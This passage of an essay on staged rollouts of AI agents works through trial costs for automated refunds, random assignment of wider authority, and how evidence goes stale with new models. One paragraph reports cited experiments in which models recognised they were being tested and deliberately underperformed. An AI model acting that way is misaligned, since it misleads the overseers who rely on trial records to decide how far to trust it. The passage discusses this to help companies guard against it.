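Every stage delays useful work, and sometimes the delay does harm. If Waymo's cars were as safe in a new city as they have been overall, a delay that left ten million miles to human drivers would lead to about 31 more injury crashes. A regulator can't assume that waiting is safe, although Waymo can't be sure its cars will do as well in the new city until it tests them there.

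Short trials give the most information for their cost. While the shop's staff check the agent's decisions, the shop forgoes the $3 that automation would save on each refund. Checking 300 refunds therefore costs $900, and has a 95% chance of exposing an agent that errs 1% of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence costs another $8,100, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 costs $81,000 more. The longer trials are worth paying for only if the shop wants to automate decisions where a single mistake is very expensive. It can keep automating the small refunds in the meantime.

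A company can also give an agent wider authority on a small random share of tasks. If it lets the agent handle 1% of large refunds alone, it limits the damage and can compare the results with the other 99%. Because the refunds are chosen at random, a clear difference in errors is good evidence about the effect of the wider authority. Few of the companies and agencies that have expanded their systems have produced evidence this good.

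A more serious objection is that stages can give false assurance. HMRC's pilot, for example, stopped being a guide to its national rollout once staff moved the job check. An AI model can also behave differently in a trial than in real use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested, and others in which models deliberately did worse on tests. A clean record from a model that behaves differently under test is much weaker evidence than the 3/n bound implies. Companies can reduce this risk by checking random samples of ordinary work after they widen a system's authority, as carefully as they did in the trial.

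The evidence also goes out of date. A trial of 30,000 refunds takes the shop 150 days, twice as long as the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor. If the shop switches to the new model, it has to start counting again, even if the new model is probably better. It could avoid some of this repetition by testing the new model on the shop's stored past cases. For the largest refunds, the shop may never complete a trial before the next model arrives, and would do better to keep requiring a person's approval or limit what a mistake can cost.
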